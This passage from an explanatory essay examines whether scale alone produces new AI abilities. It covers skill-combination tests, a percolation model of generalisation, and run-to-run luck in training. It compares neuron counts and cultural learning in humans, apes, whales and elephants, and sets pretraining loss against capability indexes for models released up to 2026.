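The simple q^k rule overestimates these results. GPT-4's score on pairs corresponds to a q of about 0.97, which would give 83% for six skills, nearly three times the actual score. Fitting more skills into a short text seems harder than using each one separately.

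Yu and colleagues estimated how many of the combinations could have occurred in the training text. They used a stricter version of the test that left out the most common skills and gave no points for naming a skill outright. From the frequencies of skills and topics in RedPajama, a public collection of text, they calculated that at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones would have appeared there. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations and 8% of the six-skill ones, so at least a third of its successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, must have been new combinations. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, and if it was ten times as large as the estimate allows, the argument fails for five skills but still works for six.

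The test provides much less evidence about the rule that tenfold scaling doubles the number of skills. The three LLaMA-2 models span a tenfold range of parameters, but they were all trained on the same data. From smallest to largest, they scored 5%, 22% and 28% on pairs of skills. On sets of three, the middle-sized model scored highest, at 5%.

### When scattered facts join up

A network can go beyond its training data by combining skills. It can also do so by learning which things belong together, which Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They invented a language with 900 entities (nouns, in effect) and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A sentence could give an entity only certain properties from its own class. They trained a small transformer on fresh sentences at every step, so unlike the networks that grokked, it rarely saw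 the same example twice.

The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which verbs fit which subjects and objects, and soon afterwards it got much better at other tasks, such as putting scrambled sentences in order. Descriptive properties took longer; for thousands of steps the network scored about 15% on them, roughly what it could have scored by memorizing the pairs it had seen. Then the score began to climb, eventually reaching between 30% and 35%. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorization alone would have given 20% at best, so the network must have been generalizing to new pairs.

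Their explanation comes from percolation theory, which describes how scattered connections join into a network. In this graph, a line connects an entity to a property whenever the two have appeared together. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, another property of "man" probably suits "lawyer" too. With few lines, the graph consists of small islands, so this kind of inference can reach only a few properties. Once the number of lines passes roughly the square root of the number of possible pairs, a large part of the graph joins into one cluster. A class here has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so about 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs would be enough.

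Under this theory, a network can learn an unseen pair if some chain of seen pairs connects its two members. If no chain does, further inference from the same data will not help, and the ability is strictly out of reach, though for lack of data rather than size.

The theory also predicts that the delay before the change grows as the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties would double it. When Lubana and colleagues varied that number, the scores on descriptive properties followed the prediction, but the delay for unscrambling grew as the 1.5th power, so four times as many properties made it eight times as long. The exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. They have no explanation for this discrepancy. The square-root prediction is still a better test than most in this field, because it came from the mathematics of graphs and the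 data could have contradicted it.

### Same recipe, different luck

All these theories assume that a network of a given size has a definite set of abilities. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on addition with different random seeds, and each run either learned to handle longer sums or failed to. This suggests that a network of a given size has only some probability of acquiring each ability, which averaging over seeds hides. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score zero, and that the probability of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average scores are then 18%, 36%, 54% and 72%, which rise smoothly even though every individual run scores either 90% or zero.

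Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in language models of more practical size. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values 80 times and continued training them on a mix of news text and 10% MMLU exam questions. The runs with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two groups. One scored near zero because it never produced answers in the right format, and the other scored 25% or more. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run reached roughly chance level or better. Adding exam questions had the same effect as adding parameters, since none of the small models failed once the questions made up more than 20% of the mix. The loss on the exam answers also split into two groups, while the distribution of pretraining loss across the 80 runs had a single peak. Pretraining loss can therefore follow a smooth scaling law even when an ability appears with some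 random seeds and not others.

Resetting two layers is a rough substitute for training from scratch, and the models mostly relearned the answer format. A grammar experiment avoids both problems. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions ("My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?") from examples that fitted two rules, the correct one based on sentence structure and a superficial one based on word order. On test sentences where the rules give different answers, networks with three layers scored around 70%, following neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero. The extra layers let a network apply one rule consistently, which is a good candidate for a new mechanism, but which rule it applied was a matter of chance.

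Baherwani and colleagues examined what unlucky training runs lack. They used ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating a sequence, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller networks never did. The researchers then took a network from just before its jump in performance and gave up to 16 of its attention heads the patterns they would have just after it. This restored most of the missing performance, which suggests that the rest of the network was already close to supporting the ability. A small network without the ability may therefore be large enough for it but have failed to learn a few crucial attention patterns.

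Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times in three runs with different seeds. They showed this only for selected tokens. Their model was also larger, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the timing of common skills may depend less on chance at that size.

### Forecasting a particular ability

No one has yet used any of these theories to predict a specific ability of a large language model before it appeared. Michaud and colleagues suggest this might be done by estimating how often a skill would improve predictions in the training text. If a skill came up once in ten million tokens and a network needed a thousand examples to learn it, the network would have to train on ten billion tokens. But someone would have to think of the skill beforehand and know both numbers. For real language, the researchers could identify skills only by analysing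 a model that already had them.

Which skills a model can learn also depends on more than scale. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to argue that a more expressive network design can learn more tasks with the same parameters and data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the number of skills depends on the amount of unique text as well as the number of parameters, because repeated passes over the same text supply no new rare skills. A forecast based on one design and one corpus could therefore be wrong for a different design or corpus.

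Wang and colleagues applied their theory to training. They measured when tokens became learnable, then gave more weight to text whose tokens did so during a chosen stage of training. This made the loss on held-out text fall 11% faster, which shows that learning times contain information about what will help a network next, although the researchers had to measure those times first.

A forecast that accounts for luck would have to give probabilities. Researchers can estimate these for small networks by training hundreds of them, as Zhao and colleagues did, but doing the same for the largest models would be too expensive. If seven in ten training runs at some size would produce an ability, a developer who trains only one model of that size has a three-in-ten chance of getting a model without it.

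## What larger brains show about scale

Brains, like artificial networks, are learned systems that have grown. A human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's, and people talk, farm and prove theorems while chimpanzees do not. This is the one known case in which a learned system grew and its abilities changed greatly, so people who expect scale to produce new kinds of ability often cite it.

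They argue roughly that humans and chimpanzees share a fairly recent ancestor, so the brain's design had little time to change, and the most obvious change was in size. Yet no chimpanzee could learn calculus, however long it lived. They conclude that a threefold increase in size was enough to produce abilities that had been out of reach, and that growth might do the same for an artificial network.

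A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), an essay on how fast AI might pass through the human range, guessed that general intelligence is of little use to an animal until it nears the human level. If so, evolution would never have selected strongly for it, and human brains could not differ much in design from those of other mammals. Grace replied that such a trait should be either missing or well developed, as flight is, whereas animals seem to cover a range of intelligence.

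It is also hard to tell how sudden the change was. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent gap between human and animal minds to the extinction of all our closest relatives. Intermediate cases are missing here, as they are for Gopher, where nobody trained any models between the two largest sizes.

### Counting neurons

Brain mass is a poor measure of scale because neurons differ in size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop the isotropic fractionator, a method for counting neurons. Researchers grind preserved brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, evenly suspended in the liquid. They stain the DNA, count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and multiply to estimate the total. They then use an antibody that binds to a protein in neurons to find what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

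These counts show that brain weight increases with neuron number at different rates in different groups of mammals. According to Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, because the neurons get bigger too. In primates it is only 11 times as heavy. At these rates, a 1.5-kilogram rodent brain would hold about 12 billion neurons, and a primate brain of that weight about 93 billion. The human brain has about 86 billion, so in this respect it is typical of a primate brain its size. Its cortex has 16 billion neurons, fewer than the 25 billion that the primate rule predicts.

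The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that the true average for men could be between 73 and 99 billion, and cites another team that found an average of 67 billion in five elderly women. But those women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams. For that weight, the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons and the rodent rule about 11 billion, so even the lower count is much closer to the primate prediction.

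The counts support the premise that the human brain grew by adding more of the usual cells, but they do not show that the wiring stayed the same. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, finds that monkeys and people share basic functions such as working memory, but that in people these functions have moved towards the back of the lateral prefrontal cortex and the region at the very front has grown greatly.

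### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people but do not outthink them, so a larger brain alone is not enough for greater intelligence. Ranking species by the number of neurons in the cortex gives a different order from ranking them by brain size. All the counts below come from the fractionator.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
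| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6 to 7 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion |

This reply has a weakness, because Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed a different measure, the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum, and by that measure the elephant far exceeds humans. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in one elephant's brain, three times the human total, with 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. The researchers suggested that the extra neurons serve the trunk or very low-pitched communication, and concluded that the cortex is what matters. They may well be right, but because the measure changed after a counterexample, the revised hypothesis needs to be tested on new cases.

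Whales could help show whether scale alone produces new abilities, but researchers disagree about how many neurons they have. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) studied ten long-finned pilot whales using stereology, counting cells in small sampled volumes of sliced tissue and scaling up. They estimated 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, almost twice the human number, and rejected the idea that neuron numbers explain human superiority. The team behind the isotropic fractionator, another cell-counting method, had predicted about 3 billion for a pilot whale.

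In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues then counted the neurons of the minke whale in the table. An earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons for that species, four times their result. They attribute the difference to undersampling because the earlier study counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But a small sample should make estimates noisy, not consistently too high. The chance error on a count of 200 is about 7%, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion neurons. One of the methods must have a bias, perhaps in where researchers took samples or which cells they recognised as neurons.

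Other researchers have found that the fractionator and careful stereology give similar counts on the same tissue. But the new count covers one animal from a different branch of the whales, and nobody has yet used the fractionator on a pilot whale. If the figure of 37 billion is right, the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people do more than whales.

### What more capacity could add

A neuron count does not explain how extra neurons would produce a new ability. As an explanation, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that human uniqueness comes largely from a general increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between its parts, with no special module for language or social life.

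Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example is the sequence ABAB. A learner who can hold only three items sees AB or ABA, which isn't enough to tell that a pair repeats. They also used a model that looks for the shortest program that generates a sequence. For very short sequences, no program is shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner can only memorise. Once memory holds more than about four or five items, shorter programs become possible, and so do general rules. Unless it could keep notes, the learner with the smaller memory would miss the rule however long it studied, so a small difference in size would put the rule out of its reach.

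People learn and remember much more than other primates. In one task, the subject finds food by picking the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. People can memorise more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. However, the children already had language and years of human upbringing, so their scores do not measure capacity alone.

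The threshold of four items does not separate chimpanzees from people well either. In a test that flashed numerals on a screen for less than a second, practised chimpanzees performed within the human range with five items. With six, they scored 65% and people scored 80%. Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem that computers whose memory grows extremely slowly with the length of the input can recognise only patterns that a computer with a fixed memory can recognise. But every real brain has a fixed memory, so in the theorem's terms chimpanzees and people belong to the same class.

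### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that human minds represent the world differently from those of other animals. They accept that animals learn how things look and which things go together, but they think only people reinterpret such relations in terms of abstract roles, for example by seeing that a nest is to a bird what a kennel is to a dog. They also deny that language or culture alone can explain the difference.

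One of their main pieces of evidence is a matching test on two baboons and two people. The subjects saw a set of icons, either all the same or all different, and had to choose another set of the same kind. Both species learned the task with 16 icons in the first set. When the researchers cut that set to two icons, the people were hardly affected, but the baboons' accuracy fell to chance whenever the icons differed.

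Penn and colleagues conclude that the baboons were judging how varied each display looked. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, is 4 bits for 16 different icons, 1 bit for two different icons and zero for identical icons. A display of two different icons is therefore harder to tell from one with no variety. People treat "same" and "different" as separate categories, so the number of icons matters little to them. The baboons' difficulty with two icons is hard to reconcile with the capacity account, because two icons should burden memory less than sixteen.

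Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that the difference between species is less sharp. Chimpanzees who have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can compare relations, and some crows and monkeys pass simple versions of the test. Children under four usually fail unless someone gives them a word for the relation. If learning a symbol is enough for an ape to pass, the ape probably already had most of what it needed. The baboon result still shows that two species can get the same score by different procedures, as two networks can.

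### Social learning and accumulated culture

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has looked for the difference between humans and other apes in how people learn from one another. He and Hannes Rakoczy, whom Penn and colleagues quote, claimed that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. Nobody can test this directly, but a team that included Tomasello compared apes with preschool children.

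The children were about two and a half years old. According to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, the team tested 105 of them, along with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007) reports that the children and chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world, but the children did better than both ape species on social tasks.

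A general gain in capacity should have helped with both physical and social tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that an ape can do whatever a child can until the child is about three. The apes in the study were 3 to 21 years old, so the team compared mostly mature apes with children whose brains still had years to grow. The age difference may explain the equal scores on physical tasks, but not why the children were already ahead on social ones. Part of that lead could come from the testers being human.

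Apes can learn socially. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, found that chimpanzees could learn from others what they had failed to work out alone. In an earlier experiment with a puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied solutions of one or two stages, but only children managed all three. The difference between the children and the other animals again looks like one of degree.

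Small differences in learning can have large effects when knowledge accumulates. Suppose that a group invents v techniques per generation and that the young learn a share r of what their elders know. The stock of techniques settles at

stock = v / (1 − r)

If a group invents one technique per generation and each generation learns 90% of the techniques the last one knew, the group ends up with 10 techniques. At 99%, it ends up with 100, so learning a tenth more makes the stock ten times as large.

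The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts most weight on this accumulation, arguing in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. Early history supports him. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that hunter-gatherers in Central Europe made sequences of marks that required about as much information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared more than 30,000 years later. Something other than brain capacity must have caused most of that delay.

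If people invent and preserve techniques together, larger populations should have more of them. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 by comparing the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool. Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71, which is between five and six times as many for a population 250 times as large. The pattern is loose, since Tikopia had 22 kinds with 1,500 people, more than the 19 in the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people.

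Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. Several studies of hunter-gatherers had found that the risk of going hungry predicts how complex their tools are better than population size does. A comparison of ten societies also can't show whether larger populations lead to better tools or better tools lead to larger populations, because better fishing tools feed more people.

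Culture can't be the whole explanation, since apes who grow up with it absorb only a little. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project that taught a child and a bonobo to communicate with a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. Testing began when both were two and lasted nine months. In that time the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced, but had trouble with long requests, such as being asked to hand over two different foods. The result is only suggestive because the project had one learner of each species, and a bonobo's brain differs from a child's in wiring as well as size.

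### Differences between people

*The uniqueness of the human brain* summarises three studies of adults, which found 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion and 7.2 to 14.4 billion cortical neurons. Some of this spread comes from differences in method, but the lowest human count is still close to the chimpanzee's 6 to 7 billion. Nothing suggests that people with low counts have minds between a typical human's and a chimpanzee's. If the number of cortical neurons explained the step from chimpanzee to human, one might expect it to explain differences between people too.

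Comparing people by brain size also reveals little about scale. In the five women whose data Goriely examined, heavier brains did not tend to contain more neurons. Herculano-Houzel warns against ranking people by brain size and cites a study that found no significant correlation between brain size and general ability within families. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence scores across people, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores.

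People's achievements vary far more than their brain sizes, but Grace argues that much of the variation in human intelligence may come from harmful mutations in a good design, just as some rocket cars of the same design might barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A small artificial network is not a damaged copy of a large one, so differences between people are a poor guide to differences between model sizes.

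Breeding experiments come closer to a fair test. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) studied guppies from lines bred for different brain sizes. The lines differed by more than 15% in relative brain mass and by a matching amount in number of neurons, and earlier tests had found cognitive differences between them. The larger-brained fish are still guppies, just as critics of speed say a faster dog would still be a dog, but a 15% difference is tiny compared with the threefold difference between chimpanzees and humans.

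### From brains to artificial networks

The human case does not meet the standard set earlier for crediting scale alone, because wiring and childhood changed along with brain size, and culture then built on these changes. Nautilus reports a model in which intelligence and early birth reinforced each other, since helpless infants need clever parents. Human children also mature much more slowly than apes. In network terms, the larger brain came with a changed design, longer training and much better data.

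These factors probably multiply one another's effects. A human brain might achieve little without culture, and the bonobo achieved little even with a good deal of it, so the question of what percentage of the difference came from size may have no answer. This weakens the claim that tripling the size of a network should have an effect like that of tripling brain size in human evolution, although the extra capacity may still have been necessary for the other factors to have their effect.

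An elephant's total number of neurons is a poor guide to its abilities because most of them are in the cerebellum. A network's parameter count can mislead in the same way when designs differ. The nearest equivalent to a parameter is a connection between neurons rather than a neuron itself, and the fractionator does not count connections.

Evidence from brains and evidence from networks are also less independent than they seem. Cantlon and Piantadosi support their theory partly with language models that score near the minimum on some tasks until they have billions of parameters. Citing their theory as a reason to expect such jumps in language models is therefore circular. Some of the jumps also resulted from how the tasks were scored.

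Language models also acquire culture differently from people. Small and large models can train on the same text, which already contains knowledge that people took thousands of years to work out. Making a model bigger might therefore reproduce the part of the human advantage that came from being able to absorb this knowledge, but not whatever part came from accumulating it. The child and the bonobo at their keyboards are the closest natural comparison to two sizes of model trained on the same data.

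## Separating scale from better methods

A fair test of scale would compare a small and a large language model trained in the same way, just as the child and the bonobo learned from the same keyboards. Developers rarely publish such pairs for their best models. But in December 2026, Kaplan released figures that allow the opposite comparison between models that predicted text about equally well after pretraining but ended up with very different abilities.

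### Equal loss, unequal ability

The losses and AECI values below are Kaplan's, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last two columns come from Epoch AI, which lists its own index values and the settings it used for each model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's index | Long thinking before answering |
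|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 | No |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 | Yes |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' losses are not comparable because each company uses its own data and units. Within each company, though, AECI rose with little or no change in loss. It rose by 22 points in under a year from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed, and by 10.5 points across the three Sonnets at the same loss. These gains are large, since ten points can raise the expected score on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%.

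If two models predict unseen text equally well, pretraining has probably left them about equally strong, so most of the difference in their scores must come from what the developers did afterwards. Comparing them is a natural experiment, because it holds the effect of pretraining roughly constant even though nobody designed it to.

GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much size contributes. According to Mowshowitz, it was OpenAI's one notable increase in size between 2023 and late 2025. It beat GPT-4o by 10 points on Epoch AI's index without long thinking. Part of that gain may come from nine months of other improvements, but a November 2024 update to GPT-4o added only 1.5 points. So better pretraining did add ability. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking added about twice as much, and o3 beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points even though o3 had a higher loss.

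The main confounder is thinking time. Every large gain at equal loss in the table came from a model that wrote out long reasoning before it answered, so the comparison mixes a new training method with more inference compute. Only the step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet avoids this, and that gain was small. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for 3.6 (129 to 139) includes its predecessor's score of 130.

Comparing models with equal loss also doesn't hold training compute constant. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so a developer who runs ten times as much of it with the same method has increased scale, though not in pretraining. Two models with the same average loss may also differ in what they predict well. For example, if Anthropic had trained 3.7 Sonnet on more mathematics and less fiction than 3.5, its average loss might have stayed the same while its scores went up.

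The two indexes agree closely but are not independent. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, explains that Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's program and took most of its roughly 300 models from the public dataset, though most of its benchmarks are internal. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. That could bias a comparison between the companies, but it is unlikely to affect the one between GPT-4o and o3, which are both OpenAI models.

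In 2026, two models with almost the same loss still differed in ability. An internal Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI of 175.8. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237 and an AECI of 179.4. Both belong to the era of reasoning models, so the objection about thinking time applies less to this pair, but the gain is also much smaller than from GPT-4o to o3.

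### Nineteen open models

Matched pairs are easy to pick selectively. Ivanov instead took all the reasoning models with published parameters for which he could find both an ECI score and the base model, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured their losses himself, on text that appeared after their training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenisers. Then he fitted

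ECI = a − b · (log-perplexity) + c · (release date)

The constant c, the yearly rise in the index at fixed loss, is estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. So if two base models predict text equally well and one appears a year after the other, the later one should score about 7 points higher after post-training. Over the same period the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the rise at fixed loss equals 52% of that improvement. Allowing for the uncertainty, Ivanov puts the share between 35% and 75%.

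The equation accounts for 90% of the variance in the scores, a good fit for such a simple formula. But c includes the effect of everything that improved over time but was not reflected in the loss, such as better and more extensive reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and any tendency to train for the benchmarks. The calculation also divides a trend across all 19 models by a trend among only the best ones. If ordinary models improved more slowly at fixed loss than the best ones, the 52% estimate is too low.

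The other 48% is better read as a rough upper limit on what larger pretraining contributed among these models than as a measure of it. That share is associated with falling loss, which developers can also achieve with cleaner data or a better network design.

All 19 were already reasoning models, so the estimate covers the steady improvement after the new method arrived and leaves out the initial jump from GPT-4o to o1. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models, or to a world where developers had agreed to cap their models' loss and put all their effort into post-training.

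### The speed-up of 2024

If a new method caused much of the recent progress, progress should have sped up when the method arrived. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. It compares this with a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon tracked by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

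Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024, Claude 3 Opus could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half, more than twenty times as long. Over the same period, Anthropic's pretraining loss fell from 0.295 to 0.279.

Reasoning models probably explain most of the speed-up, but not all of it. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, five months after the break that Epoch AI found in its index. Some of the rise had begun before that release, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did not use long reasoning, scored 132 in May 2024, against 127 for Claude 3 Opus in February. However, the uncertainty ranges for those two scores overlap heavily, and the break date could easily be off by some months because it was fitted to so few leading models.

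A breakdown by company strengthens the case that the 2024 acceleration came from a change of method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration that year was in OpenAI's models. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. The writer suggests that both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, about a year apart.

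Better chips would have reached both companies at about the same time, so the staggered dates count against hardware as the common cause. The dates don't rule out scale as the cause at Anthropic, whose pretraining loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet already used long thinking well before the break that nostalgebraist wants to explain with it.

### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

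By 2026 pretraining was improving quickly again. Cotra and Denain of METR measured this acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026, the second about seven times as steep as the first. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. 机器之心 reports that METR's uncertainty range for this ratio is roughly 4 to 10.

One candidate cause of the bend is a backlog of research improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for this explanation using mostly public information. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements in several successively larger runs, using computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks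 other explanations have to improve on it.

The figures are compatible with gw's account, in which progress was fairly steady but arrived late, and the steep stretch should end once the backlog and the spare compute run out. A straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023, at about 0.91, to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, at 0.761, falls by about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice the slope of METR's first line and about a quarter of the slope of its second. OpenAI's internal model, at 0.732, shows that the steep stretch had not ended by November. A lasting acceleration, perhaps with help from AI in the research itself, would produce the same points so far.

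Ivanov takes up one version of Toby Ord's worry about measurement. OpenAI measured loss on code, and newer models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss could fall faster on code than on text in general. Ivanov measured his 19 models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and found that losses on the three correlated strongly. This makes the problem less likely, but it can't show whether OpenAI changed its training mix in early 2026.

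The change of tokeniser with GPT-4o came two years too early to produce the steep stretch of the curve, but it may have hidden some of the improvement before that stretch. If it hid as much as in the earlier illustration, the true rate of improvement before 2026 was roughly double the measured rate, and the ratio between the two lines' slopes falls from seven to about four.

Anthropic's curve does not show an industry-wide sevenfold acceleration, though it is only a partial check because its tokenisers and test text are different. From Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From there to Fable 5.2 it fell by about 0.025 a year, a mild acceleration. The loss appears to fall much faster for the internal models, from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November, but three months is a short time for estimating an annual rate.

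Whatever its cause, the fall in loss raised ability less than one might have expected. GPT-4.5 scored 10 index points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, even without a year and a half of further work on post-training, but AECI rose by only 27. METR also found no acceleration in the public index to match the faster fall in loss.

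METR researchers have since suggested that the gap between loss and measured capability may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that gains a lot from thinking longer can score higher on the index without any improvement in loss, and a model with lower loss that gains less from it can score below expectations. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

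### The compute behind the 2026 models

We can't tell from loss how much of an improvement came from scale, so it would help to know how much compute the developers used. On the day Kaplan's essay appeared, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders often overestimate this compute. He said Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including ones that had advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer. Kaplan repeats the figure in his essay and explains that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability.

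The largest model in the 2022 record, PaLM, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so a model just under the limit used at most 40 times as much. That is slightly less than the 43-fold gap between the two largest Gopher models. In 2021, that gap took DeepMind from chance-level scores on MMLU to scores clearly above chance. The increase from PaLM to most of the Claude models of 2026 was no larger, yet those models write most of their developer's code. PaLM scores 115 on Epoch AI's index, and Claude Fable 5 scores 170 on Anthropic's version. The indexes aren't strictly comparable, but the difference between them is unlikely to account for 55 points.

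This is strong evidence against the view that bigger training runs account for nearly all the progress. Its weakness is that the figure counts only the compute used in a model's own training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use enormous amounts of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training text. If one large model writes the training data for another, the second benefits from some of the first model's compute, but the figure doesn't include it.

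The disclosure also matters for regulation. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, and that Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure a better method by the compute it saves. If an old method needs 10²² operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10²¹, the new method is a tenfold improvement. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their estimate predates reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

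In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations one by one in small models and found compute savings far below the earlier estimate. Much of the difference came from the switch to transformers from an older kind of network, the LSTM, and the size of that saving depends on how much compute the developer has.

An invented case shows how. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^−0.04 with the old method and as C^−0.05 with the new one, where C is compute, and that the two methods do equally well at 10¹⁸ operations. To match a new-method run with x times that compute, the old method needs x^1.25 times. The saving is therefore x^0.25:

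| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | none |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8-fold |
| 10²² | 10²³ | 10-fold |
| 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 56-fold |

The new method would have seemed a minor improvement to someone testing it at 10¹⁹ operations, but at 10²⁵ it helps more than another tenfold increase in compute. There is no single way to divide the credit for the progress between scale and the method, because each adds more when combined with the other.

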